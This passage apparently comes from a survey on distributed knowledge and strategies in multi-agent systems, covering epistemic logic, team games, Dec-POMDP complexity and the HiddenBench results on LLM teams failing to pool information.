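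Suppose an attacker then copies the stored number. On its own, the attacker cannot tell whether this is the card number or a random replacement. If the merchant has agreed never to send acknowledgements, and the attacker knows this, it can conclude that the number is real. The following formula expresses the flaw:

¬D_∅¬(done ∧ ¬exploited ∧ EF ⋁ₓ D_{A, σ(A), σ(M)}(cc ≠ x))

The operator D_∅ covers every point in the system, so ¬D_∅¬ means "at some point". EF means "on some continuation, eventually". The symbol ⋁ₓ means "for at least one card number x", and cc is the customer's number. The formula is therefore true if, at some point, the transaction is done and no break-in has happened, but the attacker A could eventually rule out some card number by using its own strategy and that of the merchant M. Ruling out even one number counts as a leak.

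Changing the group changes the threat:

| Group | What the attacker reasons from |
|---|---|
| {A, σ(A)} | its own observations and strategy |
| {A, σ(A), σ(M)} | the same, and the merchant's strategy |
| {A, σ(A), σ(M), M} | the same, and the merchant's observations |

The attacker's own strategy must be in the group because the attacker can write to its own variables. Without knowing its strategy, the attacker could not distinguish a number it had copied from one it had written itself.

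Huang and van der Meyden recommend assuming perfect recall for the attacker, which may remember anything it has seen. For the processor, they recommend knowledge based on the current state, because the question is what the machine still stores.

The same device can replace coalition operators. Let e be an agent that observes the exact state of the environment. The formula ¬D_{e}¬D_{H ∪ σ(G)}φ means that, in the current state, group G could be following a strategy that would give group H distributed knowledge of φ if H were told it. If φ is a goal over time, H can identify a strategy with which G will achieve it. For example, H could be consultants who find a plan for a company's staff, G.

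If knowledge and strategies depend only on the current state, model checking is PSPACE-complete, the same as for LTL alone. There can be exponentially many strategies, but each fits in polynomial space, so an algorithm does not have to build the whole system. Huang and van der Meyden's *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, a longer version of the work, adds quantifiers over states and strategies. Model checking is then EXPSPACE-complete for the richest language, but stays in PSPACE if the temporal operators are those of CTL. The logic can also describe agents with perfect recall, but the complexity results do not cover them, since model checking ATL is already undecidable for such agents.

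Sometimes it also matters whether one agent knows that another knows a strategy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) studies this for agents with synchronous perfect recall. Its states include a list of who is informed about whose strategy, which can have entries such as "a knows that b knows c's strategy".

One of Sierra Miranda and Studer's examples is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. If player b knows player a's strategy, b can learn something from a's move. But in the situation they analyse, a can safely make the move only if a knows that b will learn from it, which requires a to know that b knows the strategy. They prove that model checking for their language, whose only temporal operator is "next", is decidable for formulas without common knowledge.

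### What model checkers support

Existing tools differ in how they handle memory and pooled knowledge. MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, has an operator for distributed knowledge, but it uses the memoryless semantics for ATL, as Belardinelli and colleagues note. MCK, a model checker for knowledge and time, lets the user choose whether knowledge is based on the current observation, on the observation and a clock, or on synchronous perfect recall.

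A memoryless tool can still handle an agent that has to remember a few particular facts if the modeller adds variables that record them.

### A team as one forgetful player

Team games raise the same issues and also involve probabilities and payoffs. Carminati and colleagues study games between two teams whose members share their team's payoff. Teammates can agree on a plan before the game but cannot communicate privately during it.

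One can replace such a team with a single *coordinator* who makes every member's moves. When it is a member's turn, the coordinator may use only what that member has observed. In a card game, the coordinator sees the first member's card when choosing that member's move, but has to forget it when choosing the second member's move. The coordinator therefore lacks perfect recall, even if every member has it. Conversely, any player without perfect recall in a two-player zero-sum game is equivalent to a team, because one can assign each of the player's information sets to a different member.

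A small game illustrates how a plan can help such a team. Player 1 alone sees a random bit, then publicly announces 0 or 1. Player 2, a teammate, and player 3, an opponent, each guess the bit. The team wins if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong.

If players 1 and 2 choose their actions independently, player 3 can interpret the announcement as well as player 2 can, and the team can guarantee a winning probability of only 1/4. But suppose players 1 and 2 secretly toss a coin before the game and agree that player 1 will tell the truth after heads and lie after tails. Player 2 is then always right, player 3 can only guess, and the team wins with probability 1/2. Showing player 2 the bit directly would not raise this probability, since player 3 can always guess at random.

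In most games, a prearranged code replaces pooling less well. Carminati and colleagues describe a poker game in which two players collude against a third. Their method adds a coordinator to the team, who sees the bets but no private cards, and so never has to forget anything. Before each move by a team member, the coordinator issues a *prescription*, an action for every card the member might hold. If the prescription is to raise with a king and fold with a jack, and the member raises, the coordinator can rule out the jack.

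The members agree on the coordinator's strategy in advance. The coordinator uses only what is common knowledge in the team, so each member can work out what the coordinator would prescribe, and no one needs to send prescriptions during play.

The drawback is that the coordinator has many options to choose from. With 13 possible cards and three actions, there are 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, prescriptions for a single move. If the colluding players could secretly show each other their cards, the coordinator would see both and choose among just three actions.

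Carminati and colleagues measure the difference in information between team members with a number k. Their representation of a team's strategies has size at most about |H| · (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where |H| is the number of positions in the game and b is the largest number of actions at any position. If all members have the same information, k is 1 and the size is polynomial. In general, k can grow with the game, and finding an equilibrium when both sides are teams of this kind is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem is decidable even without pooling because the input is a finite game tree.

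### One controller or several

Planning researchers make the same distinction in models with random events. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), one controller chooses actions based on incomplete observations of a state that changes with known probabilities. In a decentralised version (Dec-POMDP), several controllers each act on their own observations and share one reward. If they could send each other every observation without losing any reward, their problem would be a POMDP.

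The usual decision problem is whether some plan achieves a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps. If the number of steps is at most the number of states, the problem is PSPACE-complete for a POMDP and NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP with two or more controllers. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, but no such proof is known for PSPACE-complete problems.

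The gap comes from how the plans depend on each other. With two possible observations per step and ten actions to choose in sequence, a controller can face 1,023 observation histories. For a single controller, an algorithm can examine these one at a time. For each history, it computes a probability distribution over the possible current states, which is the probabilistic counterpart of an information set, and then finds the best way to continue.

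With two controllers, the best action for one depends on what the other will do after each history it might have seen. The algorithm therefore has to choose both complete plans together, and even with only two actions, each controller has 2¹⁰²³ possible plans.

Pooling information helps less when there is no time limit, because probabilistic planning is then undecidable even for a single controller. The decidability of ATL_iR^D therefore does not carry over to POMDPs.

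### Teams of language models

All these models of pooling assume that the members' information reaches whoever makes the decisions. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests whether teams of language models achieve this by talking.

The HiddenBench benchmark has 65 tasks for teams of three or four agents. All agents in a team receive some shared facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each agent also receives facts that no other agent has, and these point to the right answer when combined with the rest. The agents are not told that their information differs.

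In one task, four agents choose whether to evacuate people to a town beyond a tunnel, a city across a bridge, or a hill. The facts they share make the town and the city look better than the hill. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts show that the hill is the best choice.

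Across 15 models, teams chose the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent given all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best team, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1%, while the same model with all the facts scored 98.1%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Comparing the two conditions helps distinguish having distributed knowledge from using it. The team loosely has distributed knowledge of the right answer from the start, because its members' facts jointly support that answer. The formal definition also assumes that the group's knowledge includes everything that follows from its information. The single-agent score measures how well a model draws the conclusion in practice. The team score is much lower, which indicates that most of the failures come from the exchange of information between members.

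People have similar difficulties. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, while individuals who had all the facts were right 60.4% of the time. The corresponding scores for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%.

Instructions helped only partly. GPT-4.1 teams scored 36.7% on these tasks when told that their information might differ, and 46.7% when told to share everything. *BASIS* (2026) uses all 65 tasks to test a different instruction, which tells agents to consider, before speaking, what the others may know, lack or believe.

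Li and colleagues then changed the procedure on 18 tasks to find out where the exchange failed.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what has been said after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured discussion | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured discussion, each agent shares one or two relevant facts per round and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents summarise the strongest evidence and vote. Under full disclosure, the models scored almost perfectly, so they could combine the facts once they had them. In ordinary discussion, they tended to agree on an answer before the decisive facts came up.

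A proof in ATL_iR^D that a coalition can achieve a goal would therefore not show that a team of such models will achieve it. The proof assumes that the agents pool all their information at every step, and the designer has to ensure this, for example by forwarding all observations automatically. This may matter more for larger teams. In tests with GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in teams of three but by less than one point in teams of seven, although the larger teams were tested on only five tasks.
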